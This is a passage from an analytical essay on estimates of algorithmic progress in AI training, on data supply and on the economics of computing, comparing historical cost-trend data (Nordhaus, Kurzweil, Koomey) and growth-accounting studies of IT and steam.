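Newer estimates are higher and still less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. It averaged 0.168 across three such families of four models each. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

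The estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The first two model families imply a 4- or 5-fold yearly improvement, and the third, Llama 3.1, implies a 20-fold improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third value but had no strong reason to drop it. Across the three families, the range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress. The researchers had excluded distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's answers, because the compute used to produce those answers isn't counted in the smaller model's total.

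Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, reports much faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model already had. Scher looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each capability level with the least compute until then, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. He presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

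The top of his range seems too high for general ability. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Two years of 60-fold annual reductions would cut that to about 6 × 10²¹, enough to train a model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens. A model that small can do well on mathematics tests, but it can hardly store as many facts as GPT-4. Catch-up progress matters most for how soon competitors can copy a result. It need not match the pace at which the best models improve, because later developers know the result is possible and can often learn from the first model's output.

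### Where the 700-fold figure comes from

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency by training compute, but illustrate it in a footnote with training time. They write, without citing a source, that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

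A July study by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives the same number "by some measures", also without a source. An April note from METR (2026) points to the likely origin, an analysis by Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors. Whitfill estimated a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, so his figure measures hours and includes gains from methods that make the same operations run faster, such as number formats with fewer bits.

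The number of operations fell much less. According to METR, Whitfill and another researcher, Hans Gundlach, both estimate that it fell about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Running operations faster would then have to account for the rest of Whitfill's speed-up, a factor of 17 to 26. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) finds that faster operations contributed little more than a factor of two between 2019 and 2024, and almost nothing since. He warns that his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, but even an error that large would not fully close the gap.

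There is also less room to speed up operations than to reduce their number. Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that speedups of this kind always have a ceiling. A chip that already spends half its time on useful arithmetic can at most double its output.

Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calculated that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a drop by a factor of about 600. Karpathy compared the models by their score on 22 tests rather than by their loss. He also used newer chips. Gundlach estimates that the price of an operation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024, which leaves a factor of about 60 for everything else.

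| Estimate | Level to match | What it counts | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | Operations | 44 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss on text | Operations | 22,000 | 2.5–2.8 (1.5–64) |
| Ho and colleagues, to 2025 | Benchmark scores | Operations | – | 6 (1–50) |
| Scher, 2023–2025 | Benchmark scores | Operations, most economical models | – | 16–60 |
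| Gundlach, 2019–2026 | GPT-2's loss | Operations | about 30 | 1.6 |
| Whitfill, 2019–2026 | GPT-2's loss | Hours on fixed hardware | 707 | 2.6 |
| Karpathy, 2019–2026 | GPT-2's test scores | Dollars | 600 | 2.5 |

Much of the recent GPT-2 evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, with the same hardware and text. Gundlach calculates his low yearly rate by spreading a gain of roughly this size over the seven years since GPT-2.

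The contest shows that people can achieve a lot with ideas and little money. METR estimates that contributors put in about 1,650 hours, worth perhaps $250,000, based on interviews with two of them and rough estimates generated by a language model for the rest. The two interviewees had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

But many of the ideas came from outside the contest. By METR's classification, techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques another 3.0 times, and techniques invented in the contest 1.6 times. Other laboratories had paid for the experiments behind most of the gain. The contest's founder says some of its tricks are unlikely to work on larger models, and other research suggests gains from algorithms depend on scale.

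### What ImageNet made possible

Most of these estimates treat data as part of the algorithm, which can hide how much data matters. Before 2009, collections of labelled images typically held tens of thousands of images. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues then built ImageNet by paying tens of thousands of people online to label images, and it eventually held about 14 million. ImageNet's yearly contest used 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories.

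AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards. Many university laboratories could have afforded the cards, but none could have bought a million labelled photographs before ImageNet. The network's basic design dated from the 1980s. These facts are good evidence that data was the missing input.

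Those who credit compute can reply that the same training would have taken months on ordinary processors. Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected better results from both faster graphics cards and larger data sets. A large network trained on only a few thousand images mostly memorises them, and a million images are of little use without the computing power to process them. Progress in this case needed both data and compute, so dividing the credit between them is somewhat arbitrary.

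### Choosing better text

Researchers can isolate the effect of data by keeping the model and training method the same and changing only the text. Jeffrey Li and colleagues set up a contest on this principle in *DataComp-LM* (2024), with a pool of 240 trillion tokens from web pages. The best method they found was to train a small program to recognise text that resembles clear answers and explanations, then keep roughly the top-scoring tenth of pages.

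A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of this text, scored 64 percent on the 57-subject test on which Chinchilla had beaten Gopher. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 66 percent and used 6.6 times as much compute. (The two models differ in more than their data, so this comparison is looser than the contest itself.)

Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, ran a similar test in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They had a language model rate pages for educational value and kept the better ones. In models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, this filter raised scores on the 57-subject test from 33 to 37 percent and on a set of school science questions from 46 to 57 percent. Training on the filtered pages matched an older collection's result on the 57-subject test with about a tenth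 of the text.

A tenfold saving would be larger than most estimates of a year's algorithmic progress, but it applies to only one test. A filter that selects textbook-like pages will help most on exam questions. Gundlach thinks that, for a fixed amount of text, better text made training only about 2 to 4 times as efficient after 2019. He attributes much of the apparent gain to better use of data, since OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times.

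Gundlach is answering the researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Gundlach doubts this for general language modelling but finds it more plausible for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics. If Millidge is right, the estimates in the table mostly measure progress in data.

### How long will human text last?

If data matters this much, a shortage would be serious. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expect developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

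Such dates follow from a rough calculation. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is about 0.3 × tokens², so using 300 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 1,350 times as many as GPT-4 took. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer starting from GPT-4's compute would reach the 300-trillion-token limit in about five years, around 2028. Many developers would reach it sooner because they train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

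Training can continue after that date, when text becomes scarce, because developers can repeat text. The estimate of the stock already allows for some repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but that after about forty passes, more repetition does not help.

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is written by a model. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model with only 1.3 billion parameters on about 7 billion tokens of selected code and machine-written textbooks and exercises. It solved 50.6 percent of a standard set of programming problems, while an open model twelve times its size, trained on a trillion tokens, solved about 34 percent. However, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the textbooks, so OpenAI had already done part of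 the computation that the smaller model seemed to save.

Synthetic text also has risks. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the output of the one before, and the models gradually lost the rarer features of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this happens when synthetic text replaces human text. When they added synthetic text to the human text, the models did not collapse.

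A more recent source of data is the training environment, a set of tasks with an automatic check of the result. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In its DeepSeek-R1 report (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model this way without human-written solutions. The model's score on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. People supply the tasks and checks, but the model uses compute to produce its own examples, so it is hard to say whether to credit such a gain to data or to computing.

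Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that it may be easier to keep producing new training environments, partly because AI systems could help design them. Environments work best where a program can check the answer. They help less with facts about the world, which Rogers thinks still have to come from people.

### Hooker and LeCun against scale

Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, now argues that adding compute alone brings smaller and smaller gains. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she writes that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She points to small recent models that outperform much larger old ones. Within two years, models with 8 billion parameters were outperforming BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 with 176 billion. Hooker expects more from better data,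 from extra computation when a model is in use, and from systems that adapt to their users. She co-founded Adaption Labs to build such systems.

Her examples show that parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, but they are weaker evidence about compute. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The smaller model therefore used nearly twice as much compute. Better data and design surely account for part of its lead, but this comparison can't show that compute stopped mattering.

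Another reply is that progress has not slowed. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. They link the faster progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models use more compute per answer, but they also depend on a new training method, so Hooker could reasonably cite them as evidence for her view.

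Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that scaling language models further will not produce human-level intelligence because they are the wrong kind of system. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that they were basically a dead end on the way to superintelligence. One of his arguments compares their training data with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text contains too little information for a system to learn how the physical world works.

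The comparison is weaker than it looks, because bytes don't measure how much of the data a learner can use. Much of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still develop normal intelligence. LeCun answers that repetition helps because it gives a system regularities to learn.

His other well-known argument is that errors compound over a long answer. If a model had a 0.1 percent chance of going wrong at each token, only 37 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of its thousand-token answers would be correct. The calculation assumes the chance of an error is the same at every token and the model can never recover from one. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, so their accuracy need not fall this way.

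LeCun's alternative is a "world model", a program that learns from video to predict what will happen next in a simplified description of the scene. He left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which works on this idea. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), an early system of this type, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for picking up and placing objects in laboratories it had not seen. Building it still took a great deal of computing power, and LeCun objects mainly to how the large laboratories use theirs.

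## Does the break of the 1940s appear in other measures?

Nordhaus and Kurzweil give similar figures for computing per dollar from 1940 onwards. They disagree about whether there was a break because their figures for 1900 differ.

### Two readings of similar machines

Kurzweil and Nordhaus both drew on Moravec's machine data. *Exponential Growth of Computing*, the notes to one of Kurzweil's charts, lists the data among its sources, and Nordhaus writes that Moravec's work inspired his own study. Nordhaus found the data poorly documented and sometimes wrong, so he set about checking them against original records.

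Nordhaus's figures are easy to convert to Kurzweil's measure, the instructions per second that $1,000 buys. The 2002 version of Nordhaus's study gives the average speed and purchase price of representative machines for each period, with speed in units of roughly one instruction per second. Dividing speed by price and multiplying by 1,000 gives Kurzweil's measure. The last column below comes from the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*.

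| Year | Speed of machine (Nordhaus) | Price, 1996 dollars (Nordhaus) | Speed per $1,000 (Nordhaus) | Speed per $1,000 (Kurzweil's curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.18 | 5,340 | 0.034 | 0.00001 |
| 1940 | 0.34 | 5,980 | 0.058 | 0.06 |
| 1950 | 1,630 | 2.02 million | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 1960 | 18,500 | 1.29 million | 14 | 32 |
| 1970 | 1.41 million | 788,000 | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| 2000 | 1.56 billion | 2,110 | 740 million | 2.5 billion |

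From 1940 to 1970 the two columns differ by little more than a factor of two, which is closer than one would expect given the quality of the data. In 1900 they differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

Nordhaus counts the operator's wages and Kurzweil apparently does not, but this explains little of the gap. Real wages doubled between 1900 and 1940, so in Nordhaus's 2002 figures the full cost of a calculation rose by 0.5 percent a year even though the machines improved. With the purchase price alone, as in the table, computing per dollar grew by 1.4 percent a year. Kurzweil's curve grows by 22 percent a year over the same period. (All growth rates in this section are natural logarithmic rates unless marked otherwise.)

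Ordinary measurement error would not close the gap either. The largest discrepancy Nordhaus reports is a factor of three. If his figure for 1900 were too high by that much and his figure for 1940 too low by as much, correcting both would raise annual growth between those years by only 5.5 percentage points, leaving a gap of about 15 points.

Most of the gap must therefore come from which early machines each man chose and how he scored them. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, built for the 1890 American census, shows how much scoring can matter. In a government test in 1889, it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds. It could count cards but not subtract, multiply or divide. Nordhaus treats each card as one word of 288 bits. In Moravec's formula, this word length gives the tabulator nearly six times the score it would get with 32-bit words.

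Kurzweil's curve is implausible at its early end. Its value for 1900 implies that a machine costing $5,340 carried out about one instruction every five hours, while a clerk with a pencil could add two numbers in seven seconds. Firms would hardly have bought such machines if they had been that slow.

Kurzweil could reply that an adding machine does not compute by itself, because a person has to key in every number. It might therefore score near zero on a scale for automatic computing. But the rise before 1940 would then mainly reflect progress towards automation rather than a fall in the price of arithmetic.

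Nordhaus and Moravec may disagree partly about where the old technology ends. Moravec thinks machines became a thousand times faster than manual methods by 1940. Nordhaus puts the best machines before the Second World War at 10 to 100 times the speed of hand calculation, and the typical machine of the 1940s at 1,670 times. The relay machines of about 1940 can be counted as the last of the old calculators, which gives a figure close to Moravec's, or as the first modern computers, which gives a break.

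### Why the date depends on the model

Nordhaus and Kurzweil also fitted curves that favour their own conclusions. Kurzweil's formula is smooth, so it cannot show a break even if the data contain one. Nordhaus's regression can change slope only at the dates he chose.

His own results show how much this matters. In 2002 he found significant changes of pace in 1940, 1960 and 1980. In 2007, with more machines and different joining dates, he found significant accelerations in 1945 and 1985 and no significant slowdown. The change around the war appears in both versions. In the 2002 version its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 27.7, where about 2 is usually enough for significance. Like his Chow test, however, this result rules out only constant growth and doesn't establish whether the change took two years or twenty.

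There are so few reliable data points from before 1940 that at least three patterns of growth fit the record fairly well: a sudden change in the growth rate, a gradual acceleration over ten or twenty years, and a one-time jump in speed followed by fast growth. Nordhaus's other measures don't show which pattern is right, because their growth rates change at different times.

| Between typical machines of | Speed | Fall in cost per operation | Cycles per second | Memory |
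|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century and 1900–1939 | 2.4% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 1900–1939 and the 1940s | 19.0% | 5.3% | 43.7% | 11.1% |
| The 1940s and the 1950s | 47.2% | 38.9% | 21.8% | 25.6% |
| The 1950s and the 1960s | 44.0% | 42.7% | 23.5% | 45.4% |

Cycles per second, the rate at which a machine goes through its basic steps, grew fastest between the pre-war machines and those of the 1940s. Speed also began to grow faster then, but the new machines were so expensive that the cost of an operation fell quickly only afterwards. The growth rate of memory rose step by step over half a century, which on its own would suggest a gradual acceleration.

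Whether ENIAC was a sudden leap also depends on which estimate of pre-war growth is used. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, studied 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly brought more progress on some measure than another century of the previous trend would have. ENIAC was about a thousand times as fast as the relay machines before it. At the pre-war growth in speed that Nordhaus finds, 2.4 percent a year, a thousandfold gain would have taken about 290 years, so ENIAC would easily exceed the century threshold. At the pace Moravec estimates for 1900–1940, it would have taken only 40 years, so ENIAC would fall short.

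### Computations per unit of energy

Energy use provides a check that does not depend on prices or wages. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) divided the number of computations a machine can do in an hour at full load by the electricity it uses in that hour. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. This trend is known as Koomey's law.

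The doubling time corresponds to growth of 44 percent a year, almost the same as the 45 percent Nordhaus finds for computing per dollar. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would give, because Koomey and colleagues took most of their performance data from Nordhaus. Only their measurements of power use are independent of his.

Still, the early years of the series are evidence against Kurzweil's smooth acceleration. His curve for computing per dollar implies a doubling time of about 2.2 years in the early 1950s, falling steadily afterwards. But energy efficiency doubled every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958, when computers used vacuum tubes, which is faster than the average for the whole period. It rose even faster during the change from tubes to transistors, then more slowly while computers used separate transistors. Engineers had reasons to save power even in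 the tube era, since heat made tubes fail, and changes that made circuits faster, such as smaller tubes and lower currents, also cut power use.

The series begins with ENIAC, so it doesn't cover the years before the war, but a rough calculation can extend it backwards. A clerk uses about 100 watts of food energy, so adding two numbers in seven seconds takes about 700 joules. An adding machine that makes the work six times faster cuts this to about 120 joules. ENIAC drew about 150 kilowatts and did 5,000 additions a second, which is about 30 joules per addition. It was thousands of times faster than a clerk with an adding machine but only about four times as energy-efficient. By this estimate, the energy needed for an addition halved about every 18 years between the adding machine of 1909 and ENIAC, and about every 16 months afterwards. Energy efficiency therefore began to improve much faster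 after ENIAC, but without the large jump seen in speed.

The later history of Koomey's law shows that a long trend may not continue. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reports that Koomey re-examined the 2011 data and found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000. He and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD published the revision in 2016, and AMD's figures for 2008–2016 matched the slower trend almost exactly. Over ten years, efficiency grows 83-fold if it doubles every 1.57 years, but only 14-fold if it doubles every 2.6 years. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling.

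The slowdown was already in the data in 2011, but fitting a single line through 63 years obscured it. Since this happened even with nine years of good measurements, a change as large could also be hidden in the few rough points from before 1940.

Most computers also rarely run at full load. Business servers did so only 5 to 15 percent of the time. Koomey finds that between 2008 and 2016, efficiency improved faster in typical use, which includes long idle periods, than at full load.

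### How fast machines spread

Installed capacity can grow quickly even when the machines barely improve, if people buy many more of them. Before 1920 they did. Nordhaus estimates the production of calculating machines, leaving out abacuses and counting boards:

| By the end of | Machines made to date | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 330 | – |
| 1880 | 690 | 2.1-fold |
| 1890 | 1,500 | 2.2-fold |
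| 1900 | 8,200 | 5.5-fold |
| 1910 | 130,000 | 16-fold |
| 1920 | 910,000 | 7-fold |

For most of the nineteenth century, calculators were curiosities. The best-selling early model, Thomas de Colmar's arithmometer, was as big as an upright piano, and its makers had built only a few hundred by 1865. Mass sales began with the keyboard machines that Dorr Felt and William Burroughs invented in the mid-1880s. These machines let clerks enter numbers quickly, which helped growing businesses that needed faster and more accurate bookkeeping.

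The total number of calculators rose about 600-fold between 1890 and 1920, doubling every 3.2 years. According to Koomey and colleagues, the number of personal computers in use worldwide rose 568-fold between 1980 and 2008, doubling about every 3.1 years. The calculator figures include machines that owners had already scrapped, so the comparison slightly favors calculators. If one counts machines and ignores what each can do, computing seems to have spread at almost the same pace in both periods.

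The production figures are estimates, and better records still turn up. Communications of the ACM describes documents found in Bern in 2018 that give the first exact production count, 5,074, for the Millionaire, a Swiss calculator first sold in 1897. Correcting the count for one such model would hardly change a total of 910,000, and even a twofold error in that total would change the growth rate by only about two percentage points.

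Nordhaus estimates that American computing capacity per hour worked, measured in his hand-calculation units, rose from 0.001 in 1900 to one by mid-century and 10¹² in 2005. These figures imply growth of 14 percent a year in the first half-century and 50 percent a year afterwards. Capacity was therefore growing quickly long before electronic computers, though much more slowly than it did later.

The production table suggests that most of the early growth came before 1920. In 1900 there were at most 8,200 machines, each about six times as fast as a person, and about 27 million American workers. That makes roughly 0.002 units per worker, or somewhat less because many of the machines were in Europe. This is consistent with Nordhaus's figure. By 1920 there were up to 910,000 machines, typically about 18 times as fast as a person, and about 41 million workers, or roughly 0.4 units per worker. Even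 if half the machines were abroad, capacity per worker had grown at least a hundredfold in twenty years.

Electronic computers probably contributed little even in 1950. Supplying one unit for each of about 60 million American workers would have taken about 500 typical computers of the 1950s, and far fewer existed. According to *Computers and Science* (2026), 184 American research universities built computing centres between 1951 and 1969, although Howard Aiken, who designed Harvard's Mark I, had said in the late 1940s that there would never be enough work for more than one or two electronic computers. Desk calculators probably still supplied most of the country's capacity in 1950, so for this measure the break came in the 1950s, about ten years after Nordhaus's date for price.

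### The world's capacity from 1986 to 2007

The broadest count of installed capacity starts too late to show a break in the 1940s. In *The world's technological capacity to store, communicate, and compute information*, Hilbert and López (2011) tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007. They estimated that by 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second.

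| Capacity | Growth per year | Implied gain over 21 years |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | about 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | about 180-fold |
| Stored information | 23% | about 77-fold |

This series starts too late to test for a break in the 1940s, but it does show that computing grew much faster than storage or communication. Hilbert's *Information & Communication Quantity* later extended the storage and communication estimates to 2014, but not the computing estimates, which still end in 2007.

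Growth of 58 percent a year is 46 percent as a natural logarithmic rate, again close to Nordhaus's figure for price. The match is partly a coincidence, because installed capacity should grow faster than computing per dollar when people spend more on computers each year, and Nordhaus finds that the cost of computation fell by 64 percent a year after 1980. Data from Koomey and colleagues also suggest faster growth in capacity. They count 52 times as many personal computers in 2008 as in 1985 and find that the performance of each doubled every 1.5 years, which together imply logarithmic growth of about 63 percent a year.

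Part of the gap probably arises because other devices still held much of the world's computing capacity in the mid-1980s, so counting only personal computers starts from too low a base. The studies also measure performance differently. Even for a period with good records and millions of machines, estimates of capacity growth range from 46 to 63 percent a year, so precise claims about the 1920s are hard to trust.

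### What holds across the measures

| Measure | Growth per year before the break | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, Nordhaus | 0.6% (to 1945) | 45% (from 1945) |
| Computing per dollar, Kurzweil's curve | 23% (1900–1945) | 42% (1945–2000) |
| Speed of a typical machine, Nordhaus | 2.4% (to 1900–1939) | about 35% (from the 1940s) |
| Capacity per hour worked, Nordhaus | 14% (1900–1950) | 50% (1950–2005) |
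| Computations per kilowatt-hour, Koomey and colleagues | – | 44% (1946–2009) |

Every measure that covers both halves of the twentieth century, including Kurzweil's, shows faster growth in the second half. The post-war rates are also fairly similar, but several of the series share data, so they are not five independent confirmations.

The size of the change is much less certain. The growth rate less than doubled on Kurzweil's curve and rose between three- and fourfold on Nordhaus's capacity figures. Only the price and speed of a calculation show almost no improvement before the war and very fast improvement after it. That contrast is probably real for ordinary commercial arithmetic, because Kurzweil's curve could be right only if calculators in 1900 were far slower than the clerks who used them.

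The date of the break also varies by measure. Speed began to grow quickly around 1940, cost began to fall quickly only in the later 1940s, and the growth of installed capacity probably did not change pace until the 1950s.

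## Did computing change the growth rate of the economy?

The price of a calculation began to fall by about 45 percent a year in the 1940s. Yet American productivity grew more slowly in the 1980s, when computers were common in offices, than in the 1950s, when they were rare. Judging computing by its effect on output therefore requires estimating how much economic growth came from computers.

### Splitting growth into parts

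Economists estimate this with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among its sources:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + remainder

The income shares serve as weights because, in competitive markets, firms pay for an input roughly what it adds to output. The remainder, called total factor productivity (TFP) growth, includes better technology, but Reed College's *Case of the Day*, a page for economics students, notes that it also includes economies of scale, a better allocation of workers and the weather.

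The same reasoning gives a rule for one kind of equipment:

contribution to growth ≈ the equipment's share of national income × its yearly rate of improvement

This illustration uses Nordhaus's figures for computing equipment's share of the capital stock, which were 0.1 percent in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000. It assumes that all capital together earns a third of national income, that each kind earns in proportion to its value, and that computing equipment improves by 45 percent a year.

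- In 1945 it adds 0.001 × 1/3 × 45, or 0.015 percentage points a year.
- In 2000 it adds 0.023 × 1/3 × 45, or about 0.345 percentage points a year.

A contribution of 0.015 percentage points to annual growth is too small to detect in national statistics, but 0.345 points is noticeable in an economy that grows by about 3 percent a year. Nordhaus also estimates that calculating machines' share of capital in 1900 was a twentieth of their share in 1945. Even if the machines of 1900 had been improving at the post-war pace, they would have added less than a thousandth of a percentage point to growth.

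The illustration uses too high a rate of improvement, because software and typewriters did not improve by 45 percent a year. It also uses too low an income share, because computers lose their value within a few years and so must earn more per dollar than buildings do.

### The slowdown behind Solow's remark

Solow made his remark about computers and the productivity statistics in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, after fourteen years of poor figures. According to Reed College, Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, estimated that American TFP growth fell from 1.66 percent a year in 1948–73 to 0.08 percent in 1973–82. Angus Maddison, using somewhat different methods, found that it fell from 0.77 percent in 1950–73 to 0.10 percent in 1973–87. Growth also slowed in all five of the other rich countries he studied except Britain.

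Computers are an unlikely cause of this slowdown, which began around the oil embargo of 1973, before the personal computer. Estimates by the economist Dale Jorgenson largely resolve the puzzle of why they did not offset it. Information technology contributed 0.06 percentage points a year to TFP growth in 1948–73 and 0.19 points in 1973–90, while the contribution of everything else fell from 0.86 points to 0.06. Computing's contribution grew, but not nearly enough to make up for the decline elsewhere in the economy.

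### The acceleration of the 1990s

American productivity growth recovered in the mid-1990s. The standard account comes from Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two economists at the Federal Reserve. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) restates their figures so that they can be compared with those for earlier technologies. Information technology (IT), which here includes telecommunications equipment, raises output per worker both when firms give each worker more of it and when the industry that makes it becomes more efficient.

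| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT equipment and software per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Greater efficiency in making IT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

The contribution of everything other than IT hardly changed, so IT accounts for the whole acceleration in growth. Jorgenson estimates that IT accounted for only about half of the rise in total factor productivity growth between 1990–95 and 1995–99, but that estimate excludes the gain from equipping workers with more computers.

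These figures do not show how much slower growth would have been without computers. Crafts points out that firms would have spent some of the money they spent on computers on other equipment, which would also have raised productivity. The figures could also understate the effect of computers. If cheap computers led a retailer to reorganise its warehouses, the accounts would put the extra output under "everything else". That row did not rise, so such gains were either small by 2001 or offset by losses elsewhere.

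### Steam by the same method

Crafts applied the method to steam in Britain. Between 1850 and 1870, stationary steam engines earned about 1.2 percent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points and railways added 0.26.

| Period | Steam's contribution to British productivity growth (points a year) |
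|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Even in its best period, steam contributed only 0.38 points, well below the 0.68 points that IT contributed in 1974–90, the years Solow was complaining about. Crafts suggests the real paradox may be that people expected so much of computers. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, a companion paper by Crafts, adds American electrification to the comparison and again finds that IT's contribution was already relatively large before 1995.

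Steam was slow to have an effect because the engines remained poor for decades. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. Mills could not use high-pressure engines economically until a better boiler arrived in the 1840s. In the prices of the day, a horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in 1800 and £4 in 1910. At the post-war rate, the cost of computing also fell by four-fifths, but in under four years.

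The comparison slightly overstates IT's contribution relative to steam's, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds nearly 0.2 percentage points to IT's contribution. Without it, IT would still contribute about 0.5 points, more than steam did at its peak. Britain was also growing more slowly; his growth accounts imply that British output per worker rose by about 1.15 percent a year in 1831–73. Steam supplied about a quarter of that growth, while IT supplied half of American productivity growth in 1974–90. Steam kept contributing for most of a century, and it is too early to know whether IT will.

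The years before 1830 matter most to the dispute about revolutions, because steam added almost nothing to growth during what people call the industrial revolution. If computing was not a revolution because output growth did not rise in its first few decades, then neither was steam. These figures fit the view that large inventions take a long time to affect output, as David argued for electric motors. They give less support to Gordon's view that computing matters less than earlier inventions, although he was thinking more of electricity and plumbing than of steam.

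### After the mid-2000s

The acceleration lasted about ten years. According to Reed College, American labour productivity grew strongly until about 2004, slumped in 2006–08 and, after a brief recovery, grew very slowly from 2010. If cheaper computing caused the acceleration, an obvious explanation for the slowdown is that computing stopped getting cheaper.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, reject the idea that slower progress in computing caused the productivity slowdown. They find that the price of computation kept falling quickly until around 2015, some ten years after productivity growth slowed. They conclude that computing power is "in no way the binding constraint" on productivity. They think the obstacle is the investment in skills and organisation that firms must make before they can use computing power well.

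The timing is good evidence against a shortage of computing power, but Coyle and Hampton do not measure investment in organisation, so their own explanation is more of an inference. They also cite Bart van Ark, who found in 2016 that investment in IT hardware had slowed even though prices were falling. When firms buy less equipment, improvements in it add less to growth. Van Ark attributed IT's smaller contribution partly to a slower fall in its prices, so he disagrees with Coyle and Hampton about prices before 2015.

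### Output that statistics miss

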